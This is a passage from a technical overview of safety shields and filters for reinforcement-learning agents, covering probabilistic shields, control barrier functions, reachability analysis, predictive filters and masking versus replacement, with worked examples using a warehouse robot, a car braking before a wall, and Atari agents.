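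Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the fatal action. Whether the policy meets the limit depends on everything that might have happened, including what the policy would have done in the right room, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, the third policy breaks the limit. If the shield blocks it in the left room, it interferes with the first policy, which was acceptable.

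The theorem applies to shields that have to work with any policy. If the policy is fixed and the model is small enough, an engineer can calculate that policy's total risk by running the same backward computation with the policy's own choices in place of the safest ones. For the trained warehouse robot, with a risk of 0.083 per delivery, the chance of at least one entry in 50 deliveries is about 0.99. If that risk had been within the limit, the robot would not have needed a shield, assuming the model is accurate, but the engineer would have to repeat the calculation whenever the policy changed.

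Heck and colleagues also develop shields that weaken one of the two properties. Their *pessimistic* shield assumes the policy would have behaved as dangerously as possible wherever the agent did not go, so it allows a risky action only after the agent has taken enough safe ones. It enforces the limit, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a worst-case shield. Their *optimistic* shield assumes the safest behaviour wherever the agent did not go, and restricts the agent to the safest actions once the risk along its path exceeds the threshold. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weaker.

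A third kind, the *saturated* shield, enforces the limit and cannot allow any more policies without breaking it. In the example with two rooms, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in the left room, and another allows it only in the right room. Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly. Instead, they work towards one using records of what the agent did and in which situations, gradually allowing more while enforcing the limit at every stage. The main weakness is that a permissive shield can require a very large set of records.

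Other researchers make the limit on total risk a constraint in training or divide it among the steps. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays within a threshold. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step its own risk budget. The total risk stays within the overall limit if the budgets add up to no more than that limit and the agent has a safe enough backup policy.

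### Two experiments with a simulated drone

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two experiments in which a drone learns to deliver a package in a simulated grid world. In the first, a second drone shares the airspace. The researchers modelled it as an opponent that tries to cause a collision and computed a worst-case shield, so the safety guarantee holds however the second drone flies. The learning drone received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for violating safety and a small penalty for every step.

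Averaged over five runs, the drone with a shield learned to deliver in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone needed, and it never violated the rule. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after violating the rule during training. The shield helped so much because it handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

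The second experiment replaced the other drone with wind, which had a 5 per cent chance in each cell of pushing the drone downwind. The researchers compared a drone without a shield to drones with probabilistic shields, which had a 20-step horizon and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The drone without a shield learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where the risk of hitting a building was relatively high. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round them, which lowered its final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. The drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned higher rewards than the other two.

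The strength of the wind helps to explain these routes. If a single gust could turn a move into a collision, the move has a risk of at least 0.05, so a threshold of 0.03 blocks it. If a collision would take two gusts in a row, the risk is at most about 0.0025, so the same threshold allows the move, but a threshold of zero still blocks it.

In both experiments the drone trained with the shield from the start, so the results do not measure how an already trained policy performs with a newly added shield.

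### Keeping the model small

The number of states grows quickly with the number of things in the model. A warehouse floor with 1,000 cells and one robot has 1,000 possible positions. With five robots, it has $1000^5 = 10^{15}$ combinations of positions, not counting speeds or loads. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may demand far more. The warehouse with five robots has about a million times more states than these methods can handle.

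Engineers can often shrink the model by leaving out features that don't affect the safety rule. The overview gives the example of a drone that has to avoid buildings, whose model can omit the temperature and the position of the target. The policy needs to know where the target is, but the rule against collisions applies wherever the drone is going. Jansen and colleagues likewise compute probabilities only for the part of the Markov decision process that matters to safety and leave the rest to the learner. In their tests with Pac-Man and simulated service robots, learning with the shield took orders of magnitude fewer episodes than learning without it.

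The models in Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments are smaller still. In one experiment, a simulated car had to drive around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area without hitting the walls. Its shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the policy received the full screen image, but the shield used only the submarine's depth, oxygen supply and number of divers on board. Computing the car's shield took 2 seconds on a desktop computer, and computing the water tank's shield took less than one second. The car with the shield never crashed, and the submarine never broke its two rules about surfacing.

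An engineer can safely leave out a feature only if it affects neither the labels nor how the remaining features change. A parcel's colour can be left out, but its weight may have to stay because a heavy parcel can lengthen the robot's stopping distance. The engineer could omit the weight by assuming the longest stopping distance for every delivery, but the shield would then also restrict a robot with an empty tray.

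Another way to reduce the number of states is to consider the other robots one at a time. In the warehouse, a model with two robots has $1000^2$ (one million) combinations of positions. Jansen and colleagues used a similar shortcut in a case study with four opponents, computing the shield for one opponent and combining the results at run time. This shortcut can miss dangers that arise only from several robots together. For example, two robots can trap a third in a corridor by each blocking one exit, although either alone would leave a way out.

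These methods also assume that the shield can observe the current state. When sensors reveal only part of it, computing good policies becomes much harder, and some versions of the problem have no general algorithm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers have still built shields for non-trivial cases by allowing only some of the safe actions.

### Computing the shield at run time

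A shield can compute which actions are safe while the agent is running, instead of for every state in advance, if it finishes before the agent has to decide. Könighofer and colleagues do this for agents that make decisions only occasionally, such as a robot that chooses a corridor at each junction. When the robot enters a corridor, the shield starts analysing the next junction. It builds a small Markov decision process from the situations that the robot and the other moving agents could reach by the time the robot arrives there, and within a fixed number of steps afterwards. It then computes the lowest probability of a violation for each choice. If another agent chooses a direction before the robot arrives, the shield can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty. The method needs a statistical model of how the other agents behave, which engineers can base on expert knowledge or learn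 from observation.

The method was tested on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which the snakes choose a direction at every crossing. Computation time depended mainly on how far ahead the shield looked.

| Horizon | Average time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 20 steps | Under 1 second | About 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 steps | More than 10 seconds | Minutes |

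Making the snakes longer had little effect, although the number of possible game configurations grows exponentially with their length, because the shield analyses only the situations that the snakes could soon reach. For comparison, Könighofer and colleagues cite a case study by Jansen and colleagues with a map of similar size, in which computing a complete shield in advance took about 6 hours for a horizon of only 10 steps.

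Könighofer and colleagues also tested adding a shield to a finished policy in *Snake*. One agent had trained without a shield, under rewards that encouraged it to cut off its opponent at close quarters. It won 870 of 1,000 games without a shield. With a shield that had a threshold of 0.01, it won 913 and never lost through a collision. An agent that had trained with a shield won 906 games with the shield in place but only 698 without it. It had not learned to avoid unsafe moves because it had never experienced their consequences. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a policy trained under a shield also needs the shield in operation. These figures come from a computer game, whose rules a model can match exactly.

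A shield computed at run time may not be ready when the agent has to decide, because the computation has no guaranteed finishing time. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend computing shields this way only where the agent can safely wait and the average time between decisions is longer than the average calculation. They also advise choosing a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points, so that the shield does not steer the agent into a place where every option is risky. A warehouse robot can meet these conditions, since a trip between junctions may take a minute and the robot can stop if necessary. The conditions rule out a controller that has to correct a vehicle's steering many times per second, because it has almost no time between decisions and the number of situations to analyse grows with every decision inside the horizon.

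## Filtering continuous actions: barrier functions, reachability and predictive control

A shield can check each action in turn when there are only a few, such as three routes at a junction. It cannot do this for a car's steering angle and acceleration, which have infinitely many possible values. The permitted actions form a region, and whenever the policy outputs an action outside that region, a safety filter has to find one inside it.

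Many filters return the nearest permitted point. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this *action projection*:

$$a_{\text{filtered}} = \arg\min_{a \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \; \lVert a - a_{\text{policy}} \rVert$$

If the requested action is already in the permitted region, the filter does not change it. Suppose an action consists of two numbers that may add up to at most 1, and the policy requests (2, 1). The filter returns the nearest permitted point, (1, 0). The nearest point depends on the units. Measuring steering in degrees instead of radians makes a steering correction look 57 times larger, so the filter will tend to brake rather than steer.

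*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes every safety filter with the same three parts: a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening. It proves that the system stays safe under any policy if three conditions hold. The monitor must accept an action only if the fallback could keep the system safe afterwards, the filter must never let a rejected action through when the monitor would accept the fallback's action, and the system must start in a state where the monitor would accept the fallback's action. The filter might never use the fallback, but it must keep it available. Barrier functions, reachability and predictive control differ mainly in how they establish that the fallback remains available.

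### Control barrier functions

Consider a car that drives straight at a wall, with speed $v$ and distance $d$ to go. Its brakes can slow it by at most $b = 5$ m/s², so it needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. Its safety margin is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The car can still stop in time if $h$ is zero or more. A filter could wait until the margin is gone and then brake fully, but a *control barrier function* allows a gentler response by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. Here, $h$ may shrink no faster than $h$ itself per second:

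$$\dot h \ge -h$$

where the dot denotes the rate of change. A car with 20 metres of margin may use it up at 20 metres per second, and a car with half a metre at only half a metre per second.

The distance falls at the rate $v$, and the speed changes at the rate $a$, the car's acceleration. The margin therefore changes at the rate $\dot h = -v - va/b$. Inserting this into the condition and solving for $a$ gives

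$$a \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 10 m/s the stopping distance is 10 metres. With the wall 30 metres away, $h = 20$ and the limit is $5 \times (2 - 1) = 5$, so the filter allows any acceleration up to 5 m/s². With the wall 10.5 metres away, $h = 0.5$ and the limit is $5 \times (0.05 - 1) = -4.75$, so the car has to brake at 4.75 m/s² or more. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² there, the filter replaces it with −4.75 m/s², the nearest permitted value. The limit never drops below −5 while $h$ is at least zero, so the brakes can always produce the required deceleration.

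The condition also implies that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-t}$, so the margin can shrink towards zero but cannot reach it. A car that starts with 20 metres of margin still has at least about 7.4 metres after one second.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general form. It applies to systems that obey $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $f$ the motion without any input and $g$ the effect of the action. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

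$$\min_u \; \lVert u - \pi(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the policy's request, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. In the car example, $\alpha(h) = h$. For a given state, the constraint is linear in $u$, so with two controls the permitted actions lie on one side of a straight line. This makes the problem a *quadratic program*, which can be solved in real time. With a single constraint and no actuator limits, it has an explicit solution, which moves a forbidden request to the nearest point on the line.

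The choice of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. Changing $\alpha(h)$ from $h$ to $10h$ raises the limit at 10.5 metres from −4.75 to −2.5 m/s² and allows the car to accelerate at up to 5 m/s² at 12 metres. Later intervention requires a faster computer, because the filter holds each action until its next calculation. Hsu and colleagues require $\alpha(h)$ to be less than $h$ divided by the length of a control step, neglecting the error from treating the margin's rate of change as constant within the step. Steps must therefore be shorter than one second for $\alpha(h) = h$ and a tenth of a second for $\alpha(h) = 10h$.

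Ames and colleagues prove that the system stays in the safe set if it starts there and the controller always satisfies the inequality and varies smoothly enough with the state. If actions that satisfy the inequality also exist outside the set, the controller can use them to drive the system back after noise has pushed it out. The car has no such actions, because once $h$ is negative, the inequality requires more than 5 m/s² of braking, which is beyond the car's limit.

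Finding a valid $h$ is much harder than using one. The distance to the wall, $h = d$, does not work because its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration. At 10 m/s and 9 metres from the wall, the condition would be $-10 \ge -9$, which no action could make true. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints in robotics have this problem. One remedy is to constrain the rate of change of $h$ as well. Another is to choose an evading manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define $h$ as the smallest distance that the manoeuvre would leave. For the car, this gives exactly $d - v^2/(2b)$. Könighofer and colleagues say that affine barrier functions, which are linear apart from a constant, are easy to compute but overly conservative.

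### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Instead of relying on an engineer to propose a margin, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes one for every state. It starts with a function $l(x)$ that gives the distance to the nearest failure and is negative inside the failure region. The *value* $V(x)$ is the closest approach to failure from state $x$ if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances, such as wind, act as badly as possible. In discrete time, Hsu and colleagues write it as

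$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_u \min_w V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

where $w$ is the disturbance and $f$ now gives the next state. As with discrete shields, the computation works backwards until the values stop changing. The states where $V$ is zero or more form the winning region, which is the largest possible safe set. The car comes closest to the wall at the end of a full braking manoeuvre, so its value is $d - v^2/(2b)$, the same as the barrier function above.

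The standard filter accepts an action if the value of the next state is at least zero under every disturbance. Otherwise, it substitutes the action that maximizes the worst-case value, which for the car is full braking. Like the worst-case shield, this filter intervenes only when it has to, and Hsu and colleagues call it least restrictive. The following table compares this reachability filter, using control steps of 0.1 seconds, with the barrier filter for a car at 10 m/s that can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s².

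| Distance to the wall | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration the barrier filter accepts | Highest acceleration the reachability filter accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | −4 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 10.5 m | 0.5 m | −4.75 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The reachability filter lets the policy act freely for longer but intervenes abruptly. If the policy keeps trying to accelerate, the car can alternate between accelerating and braking fully near the edge of the safe set. Hsu and colleagues warn of such "control chatter and erratic motion". If $V$ is smooth enough, an engineer can use it as a barrier function instead, which keeps the largest safe set and makes the intervention more gradual.

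The computation needs equations for the system's motion and bounds on the disturbances. It usually stores $V$ on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points and six variables need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the safe set for a car on a race track using five variables: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The set shrinks inwards from the edges of the track as the speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away.

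For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate $V$. Some methods use the equations of motion, and others need only experience from a simulator. Hsu and colleagues stress that a filter relying on such a network has no safety guarantee by itself. Small errors matter most near the boundary, where they can change the sign of $V$ and make the filter accept an unsafe action. The same concern applies to filters that compute $V$ inside a learned world model.

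Könighofer and colleagues note that finding the most permissive filter for a continuous system is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, even with unlimited computing power. When researchers can compute a system's value function, *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends the approach to rules over time. Its filter intervenes only when an action would make the rule impossible to satisfy.

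### Predictive filters and backup manoeuvres

A *predictive filter* checks a proposed action by looking for a safe way to continue from the state it would lead to, so it does not need a map of all the safe states. In the simplest version, *model predictive shielding*, engineers choose a backup manoeuvre and a small set of states in which the system can stay safely, such as standing still. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulation reaches the safe set without a violation, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise, it carries out the backup manoeuvre, which it verified from the current state during the previous step.

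For the car, full braking is the best possible backup, so this filter accepts the same actions as the reachability filter in the table. With a gentler backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance at 10 m/s doubles to 20 metres. With 0.1-second time steps, the filter would then prevent the car from holding that speed within 21 metres of the wall, compared with 11 metres for full braking. If the backup did not include steering, the filter would also reject some actions after which the car could no longer stop in time but could still swerve past an obstacle. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs of this kind by the states in which each filter remains inactive.

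A predictive filter can work without a complete map. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot that marks floor as free only once its sensors have confirmed it. The filter allows an action only if the robot could still stop within the confirmed area afterwards. Newly discovered floor can only add places to stop. The robot never collides if nothing around it moves, it starts at rest in free space, and it knows its own position and motion exactly.

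Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, make the backup plan part of the optimisation. At each step, their filter searches for a sequence of $N$ actions:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert$$

subject to

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \qquad x_i \in X, \qquad u_i \in U, \qquad x_N \in S$$

where $x_0$ is the current state, $X$ and $U$ contain the permitted states and actions, and $S$ is a set in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter applies only $u_0$ and repeats the search at the next step. The other actions prove that a way to safety remains. If a later search finds no full-length plan, the filter falls back on the remainder of the last valid one, and the known controller takes over once the system has reached $S$.

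This basic version assumes an exact model. Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow a model with uncertain parameters, which engineers can estimate from data. The true path then stays within a widening tube around the planned path with a chosen probability, and the filter tightens its constraints so that the whole tube satisfies the rule. That probability covers all time steps together, so risk does not accumulate as it does in probabilistic shields with a limit per decision. They illustrated the method on a simulated pendulum.

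The computation happens while the system is running and has to finish before the next action is due. Simulating one fixed backup takes relatively little computation even with many state variables, but optimising a whole plan can take a lot. If disturbances matter, the filter has to track the set of all states that the system might reach. Wang and colleagues note that for some ways of representing these sets, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. However, these representations overestimate the sets, and the error can build up along the horizon, which makes the filter reject more harmless actions.

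### From the model to the machine

All the calculations for the car use a braking deceleration $b$ of 5 m/s². If a wet road limits it to 4, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop. At a distance of 10.5 metres, the filter still calculates half a metre of margin, but the car hits the wall at 4 m/s even under full braking. As with the weight of a delivery robot's load, the engineer can assume the worst case, here the lowest plausible value of $b$, but the car will then be more cautious than necessary on dry roads. Delays also cause errors, since at 10 m/s a position estimate that is a tenth of a second old overstates the distance by a metre, twice the calculated margin. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a filter, along with feasible corrective actions and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

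Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrate the method in numerical examples.

The evidence from physical machines is more limited than the theory. Ames and colleagues describe a small laboratory robot that stayed in its lane and kept a safe distance from the robot ahead, but its underlying controller was designed by hand rather than learned. Hsu and colleagues show a quadrotor learning to hover in wind with a reachability-based fallback, and a four-legged robot with a filter, trained by reinforcement learning, that keeps it from falling when a person kicks it. Of the 47 works on provably safe reinforcement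 learning that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed, only a few included physical experiments.

More recent work also adjusts how strongly a filter intervenes. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a base filter that monitors how much room a vehicle would have left if it started braking now. When that room falls below a threshold, the filter blends the policy's command with a braking command at a fixed ratio. A separate monitor scores, from 0 to 1, how far to trust the policy on the current information. Blending avoids a sudden switch to full braking, but a fixed mixture guarantees safety only if it brakes hard enough. For the car at 10.5 metres, an equal mixture of holding speed and full braking slows the car at 2.5 m/s², but the barrier condition requires 4.75 m/s².

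## Attaching a shield to a fixed policy: masking, replacement and the loss of performance

An engineer who has computed the safe actions still has to decide what the robot does when its policy would select an unsafe one. The shield can mask the unsafe actions, or it can replace the policy's selection using a fixed rule or the policy's own ranking. These designs can all enforce the same limit on each decision, but they reduce performance by different amounts.

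### Masks and replacements at the junction

The final layer of a network that picks from a short list gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

An action mask sets the score of every blocked action to minus infinity, or in software to a very large negative number. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, blocked actions get a probability of zero. The others grow in proportion, so that the total is 1 again. Krasowski and colleagues write the result for a permitted action as

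$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)}$$

At the warehouse junction, a risk threshold of 0.05 blocks the short route. The wide route's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, and the long route's rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The expected return becomes 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 = 7.25, and the risk becomes 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015.

A post-shield lets the policy choose first. The policy chooses the short route on 80 per cent of deliveries, and the shield has to substitute another route. It can send the robot by the long route every time, pick a permitted route at random, or take the policy's next choice, the wide route.

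| Design | Wide route | Long route | Expected return | Risk per delivery | Risk over 50 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.15 | 0.05 | 9.45 | 0.083 | 0.99 |
| Mask | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.25 | 0.015 | 0.53 |
| Fixed fallback (long route) | 0.15 | 0.85 | 5.45 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| Random permitted route | 0.55 | 0.45 | 6.65 | 0.011 | 0.42 |
| Policy's next choice | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7.85 | 0.019 | 0.62 |

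All four shielded versions meet the threshold, because it applies to each decision separately. The fixed fallback is by far the safest over 50 deliveries, but it loses more than two fifths of the return. Taking the policy's next choice keeps most of the return but uses more of the permitted risk.

A post-shield that makes the policy redraw until it draws a permitted action produces the same action probabilities as a mask. If the policy always takes its highest-scoring action, a mask has the same effect as replacing a forbidden choice with the highest-scoring permitted action. Both designs also use the same safety computation. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives pre-shields and post-shields from one strategy that lists every permitted action.

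Masks and next-choice replacement depend on how the policy ranks its less favoured actions, and training does little to correct that ranking. If the probabilities of the wide and long routes were swapped, to 0.05 and 0.15 respectively, the expected return without a shield would fall only from 9.45 to 9.15, which is easy to miss. With the mask, it would fall from 7.25 to 5.75.

### Why a post-shield suits a policy already in use

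A post-shield needs only the action that the controller is about to send to the motors, whereas a mask needs the scores inside the network, which a supplier may not expose. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) notes that masks require a learning algorithm that accepts them, while post-shields work with any algorithm. The only drawback of post-shields it mentions is that corrected actions can bias the learning signal, which does not matter once learning has finished.

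A post-shield can also need less computation than a mask, which has to check every action. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a fixed fallback requires only one safe action, so the computation need not grow with the number of actions.

Masking has a further drawback when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues propose a mask that rescales the policy's full range of actions to a smaller permitted range with the same centre. If the full range is −5 to 5 and the permitted range is −2.5 to 2.5, an action of 2 becomes 1, although 2 was already safe and a post-shield would leave it unchanged. A policy trained with this mask can learn to compensate for the scaling, but a fixed policy would brake or steer half as hard as it would without the mask.

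TempestPy, a library by Pranger and Könighofer, adds shields to standard reinforcement-learning programs. The user supplies a model, a rule and a risk threshold, and the library computes the risk of every action in every model state once, in advance. For a post-shield, the user also chooses the fallback, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action with the highest estimated value. The last option needs a value estimate, which is missing if only the controller's actor was kept.

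The user still has to write a function that translates the robot's observations into model states and, except for the library's own grid worlds, the model itself. TempestPy handles only small models, because it represents each state individually. Its published demonstrations apply shields during training, in two grid worlds, so they show that the tool works but not how a finished policy performs with a shield.

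### Unfamiliar states, loops and deadlock

A shield changes where the robot goes as well as what it does at one junction. The trained robot took the long route on 5 per cent of its deliveries, but with the fixed fallback it takes that route on 85 per cent. If the policy steers badly in a corridor on that route, the fault can now affect most deliveries instead of one in 20. The shield may also lead the robot into places it never visited in training, where the network's output is unreliable.

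A shield can also cause deadlock. A deterministic policy always returns the same action for the same observation. If the fallback is to stop and nothing around the robot moves, the next observation is identical, so the policy selects the blocked action again and the shield stops the robot again. A policy that samples its actions will eventually select a different one, but if the blocked action has a probability of 0.99, this takes 100 attempts on average.

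A fallback that moves the robot can instead produce a loop. The shield may push the robot one cell left, away from a closed passage, and the policy may then steer it back right towards its old route. Neither a loop nor a deadlock breaks the rule, because a safety specification does not require progress.

Filters for continuous actions can similarly leave the system stuck at the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing an unsafe action with the nearest permitted one often leads to a state with fewer permitted actions at the next step. After a few unsafe requests in a row, almost no permitted actions may remain. They suggest choosing a replacement some distance inside the permitted region instead.

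Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) demonstrated deadlock and tried to fix it in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to cross grid worlds of 36 or 49 cells, then changed the grid. In one test, a new wall blocked the learned route. In the other, a gate that had been open in training stayed closed until the third step.

One shield looks a few steps ahead. If the policy is about to do something unsafe within those steps, the shield copies the policy's action values for the nearby states. It then simulates many moves from those states, correcting the unsafe ones, and updates the copied values from the results. The agent takes the best action according to the copy, with an occasional random safe action to help it escape loops. In effect, this briefly retrains the policy for one small area while leaving the original values intact.

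| Method | New wall: steps relative to the shortest path | New wall: seconds per step | Late gate: steps relative to the shortest path | Late gate: seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.73 |
| Shield that stops the agent | Never arrives | – | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | Never arrives | – | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
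| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.05 | 1.76 | 1.05 | 0.97 |

The shield that stops the agent performed perfectly at the gate, but only because waiting happened to be the right choice. Jin and colleagues note that if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the agent should have taken the way round. At the wall, the same shield left the agent standing still forever, but looking ahead one step was enough to solve the problem.

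The improvement depends on a model of the rewards and movements as well as the dangers. It also takes around a second per step on a tiny grid. Moving obstacles would make the task much harder, because an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of either grid.

### Shielding trained Atari players

The most extensive test of shields on trained policies used Atari games. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) took agents that other researchers had trained, checked them against rules that were not used in their training, and then added a shield without changing the networks.

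"Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience" defines 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari 2600 games. A few are general, such as not losing a life. Others are specific to one game. In *Assault*, the player must not overheat the gun by firing too often, and in *Bowling*, a throw must not miss every pin. A program detects violations from the number of lives, the score or particular pixels on the screen.

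Giacobbe and colleagues expected two overlapping groups of properties to be easy. A *shallow* property is one that the player can always keep by acting differently within the last 10 frames before a violation. Avoiding overheating is shallow, because holding fire one frame earlier is enough. A *minimal* property is one that a player must satisfy to reach even 10 per cent of the human score. Hitting at least one pin is minimal but not shallow, because the ball leaves the player's hand hundreds of frames before it misses.

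Each game had seven agents, trained with five algorithms (A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow), some of which had more than one implementation. Each agent played from 30 starting positions, which the researchers created by delaying its first move. After the start, both the game and the agent were deterministic, so 30 runs covered every possibility in this set-up. An agent satisfied a property only if it did not violate it in any of the 30 runs.

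Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 passed. Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by every agent and only 4 held for all agents. Three of those 4 were minimal properties, which an agent must satisfy to score at all. Some agents never lost a life in certain games, but every agent overheated the gun in *Assault*. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but none of the algorithms produced safe play in even half of the runs.

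The shield used the game's emulator as its model. Before each move, it simulated the next few steps and blocked any action that had no safe continuation within those steps. The agent then took its highest-ranked remaining action, the same next-choice replacement as in the warehouse example. If no action had a safe continuation, the agent took its original choice.

Simulating every action sequence would take a lot of computation, since 18 possible actions give 5,832 sequences over three steps and nearly 1.9 million over five. The shield therefore tested the agent's own plan first and explored alternatives only when that plan led to a violation. Violations were rare in most states, so the shield usually added little computation.

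According to Giacobbe and colleagues, a look-ahead of three steps repaired all the violated properties that they considered simple, including overheating. It also repaired some harder properties that the original agents already satisfied in most runs. In their detailed results for DQN and IQN with a look-ahead of five steps, both agents satisfied the shallow properties in full without further training.

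Many other properties did not improve. DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and IQN violated 21. Shielding a throw in *Bowling* would require looking ahead hundreds of frames, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the horizon.

The agents scored slightly higher on average with the shield than without it. Giacobbe and colleagues think the small size of the gain helps explain why training had not removed the violations, since the reward gave the agents little incentive to avoid them. The conditions were unusually favourable because the shield could copy the game, play it forward and rewind it. The results therefore show how much a short look-ahead can fix when prediction is perfect. A warehouse robot with the same look-ahead would do worse the less accurate its model was.

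### Training with the shield or adding it afterwards

Most comparisons of masking and replacement apply the shield from the start of training. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, agents learned to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor steady, using five set-ups of common learning algorithms, each run with ten random seeds. Agents with a shield never broke the safety rule, while unshielded agents kept breaking it even after their performance levelled off.

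On the quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave a higher average return than projection or masking, and the lowest intervention rate. Penalising the agent for each intervention raised the average return of both replacement and projection above that of the unshielded agents, and the shields intervened less often. These agents had learned to avoid situations in which the shield would correct them. A fixed policy does not learn from such penalties, so the delivery robot will keep requesting the short route on 80 per cent of its deliveries.

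*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents trained with a shield to agents given one only after training. It covers five simulated systems, including a bouncing ball, a car's cruise control and an oil pump. The agents trained with a shield performed better in some of the tests. For the bouncing ball, they also learned a much simpler strategy, since they never had to learn what to do in unsafe states.

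In the *Snake* experiments described earlier, however, the agent that received its shield only after training did slightly better than the one that had trained with it. That agent already won most of its games without a shield, so the shield had only occasional mistakes to correct.

The type of shield matters more when the policy was trained without the restrictions. *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) studied an agent that chooses its flight direction, where obstacles split the range of permitted directions into separate intervals. It compared penalties, projection, replacement and several kinds of masking on agents trained with and without obstacles. Masking a discrete list of action values was the only effective method for agents trained without obstacles. For agents trained with them, the best method depended on the task.

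This fits how the methods work. A list of action values includes an estimate for every direction, so the permitted direction with the highest value is often a sensible choice. Projection uses only the direction the policy chose and replaces it with the nearest permitted one, which may lead along the side of an obstacle when a quite different direction would be better. The evidence comes from a master's thesis on one simulated task, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it.

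The reverse experiment removes a shield after training. Grams reports that Huang and Ontañón trained agents in a real-time strategy game with a mask over invalid moves, and that the agents kept some of their learned behaviour after the mask was removed. But the *Snake* agent that had trained with a shield did much worse without it. Part of the difference may be that an unsafe move in *Snake* ends the game, while an invalid move in a strategy game may have no effect.

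### Finding where a policy needs a shield

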